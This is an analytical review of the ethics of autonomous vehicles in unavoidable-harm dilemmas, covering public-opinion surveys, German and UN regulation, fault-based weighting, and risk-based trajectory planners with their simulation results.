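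The forced choices closely matched the Moral Machine's results, but most of them changed when people could also choose equal treatment. When forced to choose, 87.7% of people saved women over men, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. Hölzer reports that the share who would save people of high status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%.

Awad and colleagues replied that the wording favoured equality. The first two answers mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally, so it could sound as if nobody would die. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this problem in a second study, with 843 Americans, where the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). Fewer chose it for age, at 61.1% according to Paulo and colleagues,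 down from 77.3% in the first study.

In their 2025 book, Paulo and Kirchmair say the second study found that 81.6% of people would save the larger group even when they could choose equal treatment, while 17.9% chose equal treatment. Hölzer thinks they may have swapped the two figures when reading the table. He reads the supplement as showing that 81.6% preferred equal treatment and only 17.9% wanted to save more lives. The difference matters because Paulo and Kirchmair call the preference for the larger group perhaps their most important finding.

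Paulo and Kirchmair are almost certainly right. Awad and colleagues, who had good reason to read their critics' data carefully, noted that equality was the most common answer in the first study to every question except the one about numbers. Bigman and Gray wrote that lawfulness was the "only substantial departure" from those results in the second study, but a jump to 81.6% support for equality on numbers would have been a much bigger one. The supplementary figures that Paulo and colleagues give also fit. In the first study, 60.0% chose saving more people and 39.7% chose equality, compared with 81.6% and 17.9% in the second. Paulo and colleagues are not independent, since two of them wrote the disputed book, but the other evidence supports their account.

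Still, the majority moved from 60% to 82% when the wording changed, so it is less solid than it appears from either figure alone. "Equal treatment" is also ambiguous when three people stand on one side and one on the other. It could mean tossing a coin between the groups, as Taurek would, or counting each person once, which favours the three, so respondents with the same view of equality could have chosen different answers.

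Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After the 13 scenarios, users could adjust nine sliders that showed the researchers' estimate of their preferences, and could set any slider to the middle to treat both sides equally. Among 585,531 users, the strong preferences for sparing humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally remained, but the preference for sparing people of high status did not. However, the sliders started near each user's earlier answers, and Paulo and colleagues point out that people may not like to contradict themselves.

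A planner needs more than an instruction to ignore traits. If a man stands on one side and a woman on the other, ignoring sex does not determine which way to steer. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore offered 102 people specific rules in place of "equality". Participants picked the third, impartial answer 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating between the two kinds of victim.

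Participants' answers depended more on the trait than on the rule. They chose impartiality in 90% of answers about sex and 74% about status, but only 41% about age, where the rest favoured the child. The sample was too small for the exact figures to mean much, but all these studies suggest that people disagree far more about age than about sex or status.

### Germany's ethics rules of 2017

The German Ethics Commission, which also ranked people above animals and property, was firm about personal traits but much less settled about numbers. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the commission, whose members included lawyers and philosophers. Kirchmair sets out the rules on choosing between people.

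Rule 8 holds that nobody can standardise a genuine choice between one life and another, or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. Rule 9 then makes four statements about such choices:

- Distinctions by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution are strictly prohibited.
- Offsetting victims against one another is also prohibited.
- General programming that reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable.
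- People involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The second and third statements conflict, because a program that reduces the number of injuries will sometimes hit one person to avoid three. The commission's reasoning contains the same conflict. It argued that cars are programmed before anyone knows who the victims will be, so if a program lowers every road user's risk equally, even the people it later sacrifices had an interest in it beforehand.

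To apply this argument to the brake-failure case, suppose four people each have an equal chance of occupying any of the four positions. Each has a 30% risk of death if the car stays in lane (three chances in four of being in the lane, times 40%) and a 10% risk if it steers. Before knowing their positions, all four would choose the program that steers, including the one who ends up on the pavement.

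The argument's weak point is its premise of equal risk. A person who walks a lot but rarely crosses outside marked crossings gains little from a car that steers onto pavements, and is exposed to a new danger. Someone who mostly travels by car gains without being exposed to that danger. The argument works much better for people who are all already in the road, since road users constantly swap positions.

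The commission did not fully follow its own argument. It refused to infer that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and held that nobody owes others such a sacrifice. But it allowed that minimising harm might be permissible when several lives are already in imminent danger, as in Kohler's example of the motorist, and admitted that its experts disagreed.

If the brakes fail, the rules protect the person on the pavement, who is uninvolved, so the car must stay in its lane. If all four people were in the lane, three on the left and one on the right, the same rules might let the car steer towards the one. This distinction is defensible, and clearer than the commission's explanation of it. However, the only part of Rule 9 that parliament put into section 1e of the Road Traffic Act was the ban on using personal characteristics. Kirchmair notes that the statute contains neither a general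 ban on offsetting victims nor an explicit duty to protect the larger group.

### Public opinion, moral theory and human rights

Surveys alone cannot show what a car should do, since a majority may be prejudiced or may not have thought the matter through. But moral philosophers disagree about numbers too, and a regulator has to choose a rule. Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, argue that ordinary people's opinions are relevant to both law and ethics, and propose a way to use them.

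Paulo and Kirchmair start from a method by Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane called collective reflective equilibrium in practice. As Hölzer describes it, researchers first screen survey data for bias, for instance by checking whether respondents had an option to treat people equally. They then compare the remaining preferences with the moral theories that philosophers take seriously. A policy gains support the more it reflects public preferences and the better it fits those theories. Paulo and Kirchmair add human rights as a tie-breaker when the result is unclear.

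Age is their main example. The Moral Machine's respondents strongly favoured the young, but most of Bigman and Gray's respondents preferred to treat people equally regardless of age, so public opinion is unclear. Moral theories also disagree. Kantian ethics, which forbids treating people merely as means, rules out distinctions by personal features, while a utilitarian would favour the young because they have more years ahead. The ban on discrimination in human rights law therefore decides the matter, and the car should ignore age.

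Hölzer finds the tie-breaker helpful but has several objections, including that Paulo and Kirchmair do not explain how to balance preferences against theories. In Rawls's original version of reflective equilibrium, people revise general principles and judgements about cases in light of each other until they fit. Paulo and Kirchmair seem merely to add preferences and theories together. If 80% of the public favours a policy that most theories reject, their method gives no way to decide whether that counts as support, opposition or a tie.

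He also doubts that human rights are a separate source of guidance. The right not to suffer discrimination rests on much the same reasoning as the Kantian objection to using personal traits, so the method may count one argument twice. The right is still useful because a treaty that states have ratified has legal and political authority that a philosophical theory lacks, but that authority does not show that the Kantian objection is correct.

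A tie-breaker may also exclude a discriminatory rule without settling which other rule to use. Tossing a coin, staying on course and saving the larger group may all remain, because none depends on personal traits. Whether numbers should count may even depend on which rights the regulator consults. Most German legal scholars read the constitutional guarantee of human dignity as barring any trade between lives, but Kirchmair argues that the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights does not prohibit a program that saves the greater number.

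The stage at which regulators consult human rights also matters. If they use human rights only as a tie-breaker when opinion and theory are unclear, a country whose public and philosophers both favoured the young could program its cars to favour them. Using human rights to rule out policies at the start would prevent this, and seems the better choice, since rights are supposed to protect minorities from confident majorities. Paulo and Kirchmair partly acknowledge this when they write that preferences which violate human rights should concern us.

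Regional differences add a practical problem. Hölzer asks whether a car would need different software in each country, and notes that too few people in Africa took part in the Moral Machine to form their own cluster. Paulo and Kirchmair suggest using regional human rights where the survey data are regional. This gives regulators a reference point, but it means the same car may behave differently after crossing a border.

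Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, would find such differences less troubling. They argue that a driver faces a moral question about what to do, while a community that regulates cars faces a political question about its shared ends and how to achieve them. In their view, each community may rank its own ends. This explains why public opinion should count for more in regulation than in a philosophical debate. But a community can choose ends that treat some of its members unfairly, so it would still need a limit like the one human rights provide.

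### Who caused the danger

In the standard case, three people stepped in front of a moving car while a fourth stayed on the pavement. Many people think this difference matters. In the Moral Machine, the preference for sparing people who were crossing legally was as strong as the preference for sparing people of high status, but only the preference for legal crossing remained in the slider test. In Bigman and Gray's second study, 53.1% would spare the law-abiding even though they could choose to ignore the difference. Hölzer criticises Paulo and Kirchmair for not discussing this preference, and considers it ethically questionable to weigh the lives of law-abiding people against the lives of people who caused the danger by breaking the law.

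One reason to spare people who follow the rules is fairness, since someone who takes a risk for their own convenience should not be able to shift the harm onto a person who took none. Another is that people rely on the rules. Pedestrians stay behind the kerb because they expect cars to stay on the road, and following the rules would no longer protect them if cars steered onto the pavement whenever a group stepped into the road. People could also abuse a program that always saved the larger group, since three friends could walk into traffic knowing that cars would turn towards somebody else.

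The first argument against discounting a jaywalker's life is that the penalty would be disproportionate. Jaywalking usually carries a small fine at most, and in some countries it is not an offence. A program that discounted jaywalkers' lives would attach a risk of death to a lapse that no court would punish with prison. Nearly everyone has crossed a road carelessly, so the risk would extend well beyond a few reckless people.

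Drivers also owe a duty of care to people who are careless. German traffic regulations require drivers to slow down and be ready to brake so that they do not endanger children, older people or people who need help. In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a 13-year-old girl had stepped out from behind a school minibus into the path of a car. The UK Supreme Court held the driver liable because he should have slowed down when he saw the bus. It halved the girl's damages because of her own carelessness, but that carelessness did not release the driver from his duty to avoid hitting her.

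A general rule that gives less protection to people at fault is especially hard to defend when it applies to children. A six-year-old who runs after a ball breaks the same rule as an adult who ignores a red light, but the child cannot judge a car's speed and deserves little or no blame. A program could exempt children only if it recognised them reliably, and perception software detects children less well than adults.

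Even a careful human often cannot tell who is at fault. The three pedestrians may have stepped out because scaffolding blocked the pavement, because another driver waved them across, or because someone was chasing them. One may be a careless parent holding two children's hands. A planner can detect that people are in its lane and perhaps that their signal is red, but it cannot find out why they are there in the fraction of a second it has to decide. The car may also be partly at fault, since it would have stopped in time if it had been going slower.

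Fault and involvement are different. A cyclist riding lawfully in the lane is involved in the danger but not at fault, while a man who crossed on red a minute ago and now stands on the pavement was at fault but is uninvolved. A rule against steering at uninvolved people protects the pedestrian on the pavement without judging the other three, and it uses information the car has about where people are and where it is heading. The rule also meets most of the concern about reliance, because people on the pavement can trust cars to stay off it.

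The rule gives no answer when everyone is already in the car's path. Suppose one adult crosses on green and another on red, and the car must hit one of them with the same force. Using fault to break that tie is easier to defend than using it to discount a life, because the careless pedestrian's interests still count in full and fault matters only when the other considerations are equal. Discounting would also require a specific weight for each life. If a jaywalker counted as half a person, three jaywalkers would still outweigh one law-abiding pedestrian, but at a quarter they would not, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify either figure. Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may reject impartiality when some of the possible victims caused the dilemma by jaywalking, and call for systematic tests. These tests would be more useful if researchers asked separately about adults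 and children, and about breaking ties and discounting lives.

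## Planning by risk instead of by certain outcomes

A trajectory planner has to compare manoeuvres by their probable results because it can't predict with certainty how people will move. Pedestrians may jump back, run on or freeze, and a person on the pavement may see the car coming and get out of the way. The standard case leaves out this uncertainty. In it, the car either hits the pedestrians or misses them, and nobody's movements affect the result.

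### Probability times severity

The usual method is to calculate a risk for each road user:

R = p × H

Here p is the probability that the car hits the person, and H is the severity of the injury if it does. Suppose each of the three pedestrians has a 50% chance of getting clear while the car brakes, and a collision at that speed kills 4% of the people it hits. Each pedestrian then has a 2% risk of dying, and the expected number of deaths is 0.06. This number would be the same if the three were holding hands, so that all escaped or none did, because expected values add whether or not the events are connected.

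Planning by risk also extends the ethical debate to the small risks that cars shift between people in ordinary driving. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) argue that the question of who lives or dies then becomes one of who bears how much risk. They follow a European Commission expert group that regards dilemmas as the limiting case of risk management. This is an improvement for everyday driving, but when harm is unavoidable, the probability of being hit approaches 1 for whoever is in the chosen path, so the question of whom to hit remains.

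### Estimating severity

How badly a collision injures someone depends heavily on how much it changes their speed. Engineers call this change Δv (delta-v). Geisslinger and colleagues calculate it for road user A from the masses m and speeds v of both parties and the angle α between their directions:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

The square root is the relative speed of the two parties. Multiplying it by the fraction in front gives each party's change in speed, which is larger for the lighter party. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 40 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 38 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h.

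An S-shaped curve then converts Δv into a severity between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, with separate curves for people in vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The constant c_area accounts for which part of a vehicle is hit. H is the probability of an injury rated at least "serious", or level 3 on a medical scale from 1 to 6.

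In the crash records, impacts on the driver's side looked worse than impacts on the passenger side because the passenger seat is often empty. Uncorrected, this bias would have led the planner to rate the passenger side of another car as the better place to hit. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) corrects the bias by treating both sides alike.

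The severity scale also fits poorly with German law, which gives human life the highest priority. The scale counts both a death and a broken thigh bone as at least serious, so the planner cannot strictly rank life above health. Geisslinger and colleagues chose this deliberately because they did not want to decide in general whether death is worse than a lifelong disability.

Comparing people inside the car with people outside it is even harder. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) models a car with two occupants that must either hit a rigid barrier or steer into two pedestrians. The car is travelling at 20 m/s, the obstacles are about 10 m away, and the brakes slow the car at 5 m/s², so it is still travelling at 17.3 m/s (62 km/h) on impact.

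Pickering and Burnham estimate severity for the pedestrians from the impact speed. For the occupants, they estimate how far the front of the car will crumple, using a simple spring model fitted to a detailed simulation of a 2010 Toyota Yaris. The front can crumple by up to 59 cm before the damage reaches the cabin, so they treat anything below that as low risk. Each occupant adds 80 kg, and a heavier car crumples further at the same speed.

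They then put both estimates on one scale of harm, and the car steers towards the lower total. Somebody has to decide how many centimetres of crumpling are as bad as hitting a pedestrian at a given speed. That is an ethical judgement that can't be derived from crash physics, even if it appears in the code as an engineering constant.

Pickering and Burnham also cite a British study of 108 crashes with pedestrians, in which about a third of the severe injuries came from impacts below 30 km/h. A planner that counted only deaths would miss many severe injuries. The one-third share is not the risk of severe injury at 30 km/h, because it also depends on how common slow collisions are.

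### The standard case with published death rates

So far the standard case has used assumed death rates of 5% at 40 km/h and 40% at 70 km/h. A curve that Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander published in 2009, from German crash data, can replace them. For an impact speed v in km/h, it gives a pedestrian's probability of dying as:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(6.9 − 0.09v))

This comes to 3.6% at 40 km/h and 35% at 70 km/h. A newer analysis by Hussain and colleagues (2019) pooled earlier studies and found higher risks of 10% at 37 km/h and 75% at 69 km/h. Those figures imply about 12% at 40 km/h and 76% at 70 km/h in the standard case.

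| Curve | Expected deaths, braking into three | Expected deaths, steering into one | Group size at which steering does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosén and Sander (2009) | 0.11 | 0.35 | About 10 |
| Hussain and colleagues (2019) | 0.36 | 0.76 | About 7 |

With both curves, as with the assumed rates, braking does less harm than hitting the smaller group. That would change only if the group in the lane were more than twice as large.

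The two curves still differ by a factor of three at 40 km/h, which is a problem for programmers who must choose one. Sampling probably explains part of the gap. Police and hospitals record fatal crashes more completely than minor ones, so a study that doesn't correct for this will overestimate how deadly collisions are.

Whom the car hits can also depend on which injuries the planner counts. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of people hit at 40 km/h and 85% of those hit at 70 km/h are seriously injured or killed. Braking then causes 0.90 expected serious or fatal injuries, and steering causes 0.85. A planner that minimised this number would steer onto the pavement, although steering causes more expected deaths on either curve.

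### How the Munich planner works

Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich built risk estimates into a complete planner and published its code. The planner works two seconds ahead and replans ten times a second. Like other planners, it generates, filters and scores trajectories, but before filtering it calculates every road user's risk under each trajectory. The filter sorts the trajectories into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above a maximum acceptable risk, and valid. The planner then scores only the trajectories in the best non-empty level and follows the one with the best score.

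A neural network predicts where each road user will go and describes each future position as a two-dimensional bell curve. The planner calculates the probability of a collision by adding up the part of the curve that overlaps the car's outline. Because the curves can extend beyond the places where people can drive, some of the probability falls outside the road, and Geisslinger notes that the planner therefore underestimates the chance of a collision. The planner also leaves out errors in detecting and locating people.

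The maximum acceptable risk limits how much safety the car may give up for speed. In one simulation, a car without this cap overtakes a slow scooter despite heavy oncoming traffic. With a cap of one ten-millionth, the car stays behind the scooter, even though it has no rule about overtaking.

In an unavoidable-harm case, every trajectory is likely to exceed the cap. The planner then ignores comfort and travel time and picks the trajectory with the lowest risk score, so its choice depends on how it calculates that score.

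### Four principles in one formula

The risk cost combines four terms. In the formulas, n is the number of road users and R_i is the risk to road user i.

| Term | How the planner calculates it |
|---|---|
| Total risk, J_B | The sum of all R_i, divided by n |
| Equality, J_E | The average difference in risk between two road users |
| Worst harm, J_M | The largest H of any road user, raised to a power γ |
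| Responsibility, J_R | The sum of r_i × R_i, where r_i is at least 0 and less than 1 |

The planner adds the first three with weights w and subtracts the fourth:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

The first and last terms have the same weight, so they can be combined. Each person's risk then counts in the total-risk term at (1 − r_i) of its normal value, so the risk to someone with a responsibility of 0.4 counts at 60%. Geisslinger limited the responsibility term in this way because, with a larger weight, it could have outweighed the others, and the car would have favoured trajectories that endangered people who broke the rules.

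The planner can assign responsibility on three grounds. Road users are responsible for a collision if it happens outside the area they could legally reach, as when a cyclist rides through a red light. Motor vehicles always carry a little responsibility because their mass makes them dangerous. Drivers are also responsible if they had room to avoid the crash, as in most rear-end collisions. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the exact values to later research.

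Geisslinger uses three invented choices between two people to explain why no single principle is enough. Harm runs from 0 to 1 in each.

| Principle used alone | Option it picks | Option it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | One person has a 50% chance of harm 1.0 and the other is safe | Both have a 50% chance of harm 0.6 |
| Equality | Both certainly suffer harm 1.0 | One has a 10% chance of harm 0.1 and the other is safe |
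| Worst harm | They certainly suffer harms of 0.6 and 0.5 | Both have a 50% chance of harm 1.0 |

The equality example is decisive because nobody would choose the first option. The other two examples are less clear-cut, and a utilitarian would accept the result of minimising total risk.

Like Leben's maximin rule, the worst-harm term draws on Rawls. But the term ignores probability, so a possible collision counts the same whether its chance is one in a thousand or one in two.

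The brake-failure case shows how the terms work together. This simplified calculation counts only the four people outside the car, uses the 35% death rate at 70 km/h for both risk and harm, and sets γ to 1.

| Term | Stay in lane (three people) | Steer (one person) |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Equality | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Worst harm | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Two terms are the same for either choice, so the choice depends on total risk, and the car steers towards the uninvolved person. The formula doesn't give people extra protection for being uninvolved. The responsibility term could do so indirectly if the software treated the three pedestrians as responsible for stepping out. But the car would stay in its lane only if r were above two-thirds, which would mean counting each pedestrian as less than a third of a person.

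Geisslinger argues that the planner meets the German Ethics Commission's demand to avoid dilemmas, since it distributes risk the same way in every situation and doesn't treat dilemmas as a special case. That seems too generous, because when the brakes fail, the software still sends the car towards the person on the pavement, even though it has no category called "dilemma".

### Results from 2,000 simulated scenarios

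Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, an open collection of traffic situations. Some come from recorded traffic, and others are hand-made to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only its own car's risk, and with a standard planner that ignored risk. When all principles had equal weight, their planner put much less risk on pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish planner did, and only a little more on its own car.

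Geisslinger later repeated the test with weights from a survey: 53% for total risk, 12% for equality and 35% for worst harm. He also ran each principle alone. Each result is the sum of the severity H over all simulated collisions, so it roughly represents the expected number of seriously injured road users.

| Planner | Self-driving car | Pedestrians and cyclists | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
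| Combined principles | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Standard, ignoring risk | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

The combined planner caused less than half as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists as the selfish one. In Geisslinger's figures, harm to the self-driving car rose by 0.51 and harm to other vehicles by 1.07. He describes the change as a shift of harm from pedestrians and cyclists to the self-driving car, but most of the extra harm fell on people in other vehicles, who had no say in it.

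The results also make the combination look less necessary. Using total risk alone produced slightly less harm overall than the combination and protected pedestrians and cyclists almost as well. Using worst harm alone did nearly as badly as ignoring risk. Using equality alone protected pedestrians and cyclists best but was much worse for the self-driving car. The small differences may mean little, though, because a single bad collision can add up to 1 to a total.

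Lowering the cap on acceptable risk reduced total harm only up to a point. Harm fell from 15.21 without a cap to 12.00 with a cap of one in 100,000, but rose to 12.73 when the cap was ten times stricter. Geisslinger attributes the increase to the other road users in the simulation, who follow fixed paths and never react. If the self-driving car slows down or stops, the vehicle behind may drive into it.

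For the same reason, he and his colleagues left the responsibility term out of these tests, so there are no results for the most contested part of the formula. The simulated car also follows its planned path perfectly, which no real car does on a wet road. The scenarios are much harder than normal traffic. The winning programs in a 2023 CommonRoad competition solved only 36% of them in one phase and 50% in the other.

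Simulation is good for comparing planners because each one faces identical traffic. It can show that changing the weights changes who gets hurt, but it can't show how many injuries a planner would prevent on real roads. The harm totals depend on the same injury model that the planner uses, so a mistake in the model would distort both the car's choices and its score.

The university planned to follow the simulations with road tests in its research vehicle, EDGAR, according to a press release on Presseportal. Such tests can show whether the software works with real sensors and around real drivers, but they will reveal little about cases where harm is unavoidable, which are so rare that one test vehicle will probably never encounter one.

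### Whether the principles fit together

In 2023, Kirchmair and Paulo criticised the planner in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the journal that had published it. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), they objected that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

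The objection about context applies most strongly to the worst-harm term. Rawls meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society, which shape people's whole lives. He did not offer it as a rule for single decisions, let alone a rule that ignores how likely each outcome is.

The equality term also fails to capture why people usually want equal risk, which is to make those in most danger safer. The term improves just as much when someone who was safe is endangered. Suppose the calculation covers only two people, one with a 10% risk and the other with none. Raising the second person's risk to 10% increases the total-risk term by 0.05 and reduces the equality term by 0.10. With equal weights, the planner would therefore raise the second person's risk, although this helps nobody. The survey weights avoid this result because they give equality so little influence.

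Conflict between principles is less of a problem in itself. Geisslinger combines them because each gives bad answers alone, and most hard decisions involve conflicting considerations. But a weighted sum trades every principle against every other at a fixed rate, and the theories behind the principles don't supply one. For example, a philosopher who thinks it wrong to sacrifice an uninvolved person is not assigning that wrong a percentage weight in the decision.

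### Risk as other road users see it

Tolksdorf and colleagues also object that planners calculate risk only from the self-driving car's point of view. Suppose the car passes a slower vehicle through the other driver's blind spot and cuts in front. The self-driving car has measured the gap and may rate the manoeuvre as safe, but the other driver has only just noticed the car and can't tell what it will do next.

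Two road users can face different risks from the same encounter because they have different information and would suffer different injuries. Tolksdorf and colleagues claim that the Munich planner accounts for neither difference. They are right about information, but the planner does account for injuries. Its formula assigns a pedestrian a far higher injury severity than the occupants of the car that hits them.

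Their own planner calculates two risks for each encounter, one from the car's perspective and one from the other road user's. It then balances risk against progress along the route, using one of three settings:

- The egoistic setting counts only the risk from the car's own perspective.
- The altruistic setting counts only the risk from other road users' perspectives.
- The collective setting takes the average of the two.

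The planner estimates another driver's perspective by assuming that the driver expects the self-driving car to follow its planned path, with some uncertainty. Models of that uncertainty are still at an early stage, so Tolksdorf and colleagues set it by hand to low, moderate or high. They used 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 in which lanes merge, and 65 recorded on an American motorway. They ran each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic setting and three times with each of the other two.

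In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left before an approaching vehicle arrived, while the collective car waited for it to pass. In a merging scenario, the collective car took a narrow gap when the other drivers' uncertainty was low. When their uncertainty was moderate or high, it slowed down and took a larger gap further back.

Across all the scenarios, the collective setting reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with the egoistic setting, and raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. It hardly affected progress, and at T-junctions the car covered about 52 m on average with either setting. The altruistic setting did worst, because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently making others safer than the collective setting did.

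The collective planner predictably did well on collective risk, since it minimises that quantity. The trade-off is more informative, because the car accepted a small extra risk while the risk to others fell by at least as much, and often by considerably more. However, the figures are calculated risks rather than injuries, and the scenarios cover turning, merging and motorway driving, but not pedestrians who step into the road.

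The other vehicles also never react, as in the Munich tests. This matters more here because startled drivers are dangerous mainly when they brake or swerve, which the simulated drivers could not do. The method looks most useful in the seconds before an emergency, when a predictable car gives other people time to respond, rather than in the standard case, where that time has already run out.

### Who should set the weights

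Manufacturers could be tempted to favour their own customers, as Goodall feared. Lim and Taeihagh (2019) warn in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs* that such incentives can lead companies to design algorithms that discriminate between groups of road users. This would be hard to spot. Geisslinger found that the selfish planner's paths looked almost the same as the combined planner's in any single scenario, and the difference in harm to pedestrians appeared only over many scenarios.

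Geisslinger and colleagues suggest that users might choose their own weights, but they also want the values to come from a social consensus. These aims conflict. A passenger who lowers the weight on other people's safety imposes a risk on pedestrians who never agreed to it. Individual choice makes more sense for comfort, and perhaps for how much risk passengers accept themselves.

Another option is to ask the public. Geisslinger's survey presented nine choices between two distributions of risk. In one, option A gave the first person an 80% chance of harm 0.6 and left the second person safe. Option B gave the first person a 70% chance of harm 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of harm 1.0. The total risk is the same, but A spreads it less equally and B has the worse possible injury, so the choice suggests which of these matters more to the respondent.

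The analysis covered 247 of the 273 participants, excluding those who had answered a question in under two seconds. Most were German and about 80% were men, so their answers can't represent the public. The three principles could reproduce all nine answers for 80.6% of respondents, compared with about 7% for random answers. That is a good fit, but the survey couldn't detect principles about fault or involvement, because none of the people in its questions had caused the danger or stood safely on a pavement.

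Geisslinger points out that averaging people's answers produces a compromise and not a consensus, and suggests asking people which settings they could accept. The weights may also mean something different in the car than in the survey. The survey used the worst harm directly, but the planner first raises it to a power that engineers choose to bring it into line with the other terms. A 35% weight can therefore have much more or much less influence on the road than it had in the survey.

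*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) notes that the people with a stake in a car's behaviour, including policymakers and society at large, may prioritise safety, legality, efficiency and social norms differently. This adds a complication, because one set of weights has to represent all their priorities.

The planner in *Learning to Drive Ethically* uses its weights only in training. It learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) from a penalty that combines collision probability and severity, so its priorities are as hard to inspect as those of other learned systems.

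Hölzer quotes Paulo and Kirchmair's view that "we the people have to decide" whom cars should save. The public should set the ethical priorities, but few voters could say what γ should be. A regulator could translate those priorities into limits on results, such as how much harm a planner may cause to pedestrians and cyclists across a shared set of simulated scenarios. Manufacturers could then choose their own formulas, as long as they disclosed their injury models and stayed within the limits. The shared set could include scenarios from Geisslinger's work in which different principles chose clearly different paths. In some of these, the paths were on average more than 10 m apart after two seconds.

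## Braking in lane or steering away

A manufacturer could avoid most of the argument about weights by making the car brake as hard as possible in its lane by default, and steer out of the lane only if the software could show that this was safe. The planner would not have to weigh one person's risk against another's, but it would still need a test for "safe", which one set of UN rules already contains.

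### The conditions in Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) lets lane-keeping systems drive at up to 130 km/h, but only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. An emergency begins when braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent a collision. The system then brakes, with full force if necessary, and may also swerve.

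A swerve within the lane does not have to meet any further conditions. The three conditions already described, in paragraph 5.3.5, apply only when the car would cross a lane marking. The swerve must then be at least as safe as braking, cause no collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, and not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

Hölzer's summary leaves out two further limits in the paragraph. The system needs enough information about what is in front of, beside and behind the car. It should also aim not to cross the marking if the danger was within sensor range before it became an emergency. For example, a car that could detect a stationary lorry from far away should have slowed down.

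These conditions are stricter than a rule to minimise harm. The ban on causing a collision applies however many people a swerve would save, so a car may not steer into one person to spare ten. The comparison with braking is ambiguous, because "at least as safe" could refer to everyone's total risk or to each person's. In the variant, steering into the parked car lowers the total risk but raises the occupant's. The wording also compares the swerve with "avoiding" the collision by braking, which makes little sense when braking cannot avoid it. An engineer would probably compare the swerve with whatever braking could achieve.

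This wording has applied since January 2023. A Council of the EU document lists Regulation 157 among many that the UN's vehicle forum might amend in June 2026, so details may have changed. The drafters had motorways in mind, so applying the conditions to a street with a pavement is only an analogy.

### The newer UN rules

In June 2026 the same forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules are a binding regulation and a parallel template that countries can adopt into their own law. The United Nations (2026) sent the binding version, draft Regulation 185, to the participating countries on 30 July. It will take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

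The new rules work differently from Regulation 157. A manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirm that the rules rely less on strict tests with pass marks.

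Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the draft template, under which the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and, if a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to reduce its severity. Neither law firm mentions conditions for swerving like those in Regulation 157, but their summaries may have left out a sub-paragraph, so it is unclear whether the new rules keep those conditions.

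The general wording would leave manufacturers more freedom. One could argue that hitting one person is less severe than hitting three. But a car that steers into somebody who was safe has clearly caused a collision, so the safety case would be easier to write for a manufacturer whose cars brake in lane.

### Hölzer's case for braking

Hölzer's argument for making braking the default has five steps:

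1. Regulation 157 and the German Road Traffic Act both aim to minimise harm.
2. A swerve can serve that aim only if the car can foresee, well enough, how much harm it will prevent.
3. Steering away adds new risks. Other road users, including some the car has not detected, may react unpredictably. Off the road, the car may lose grip, hit an obstacle or roll over.
4. Cars cannot yet estimate these extra risks reliably.
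5. Until they can, they should brake.

Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, but he wrote the article as a doctoral candidate at Hamburg University of Technology and states that the views are his own. Mercedes-Benz has sold cars with a system approved under Regulation 157. A carmaker benefits from a default that is easy to test and defend in court, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

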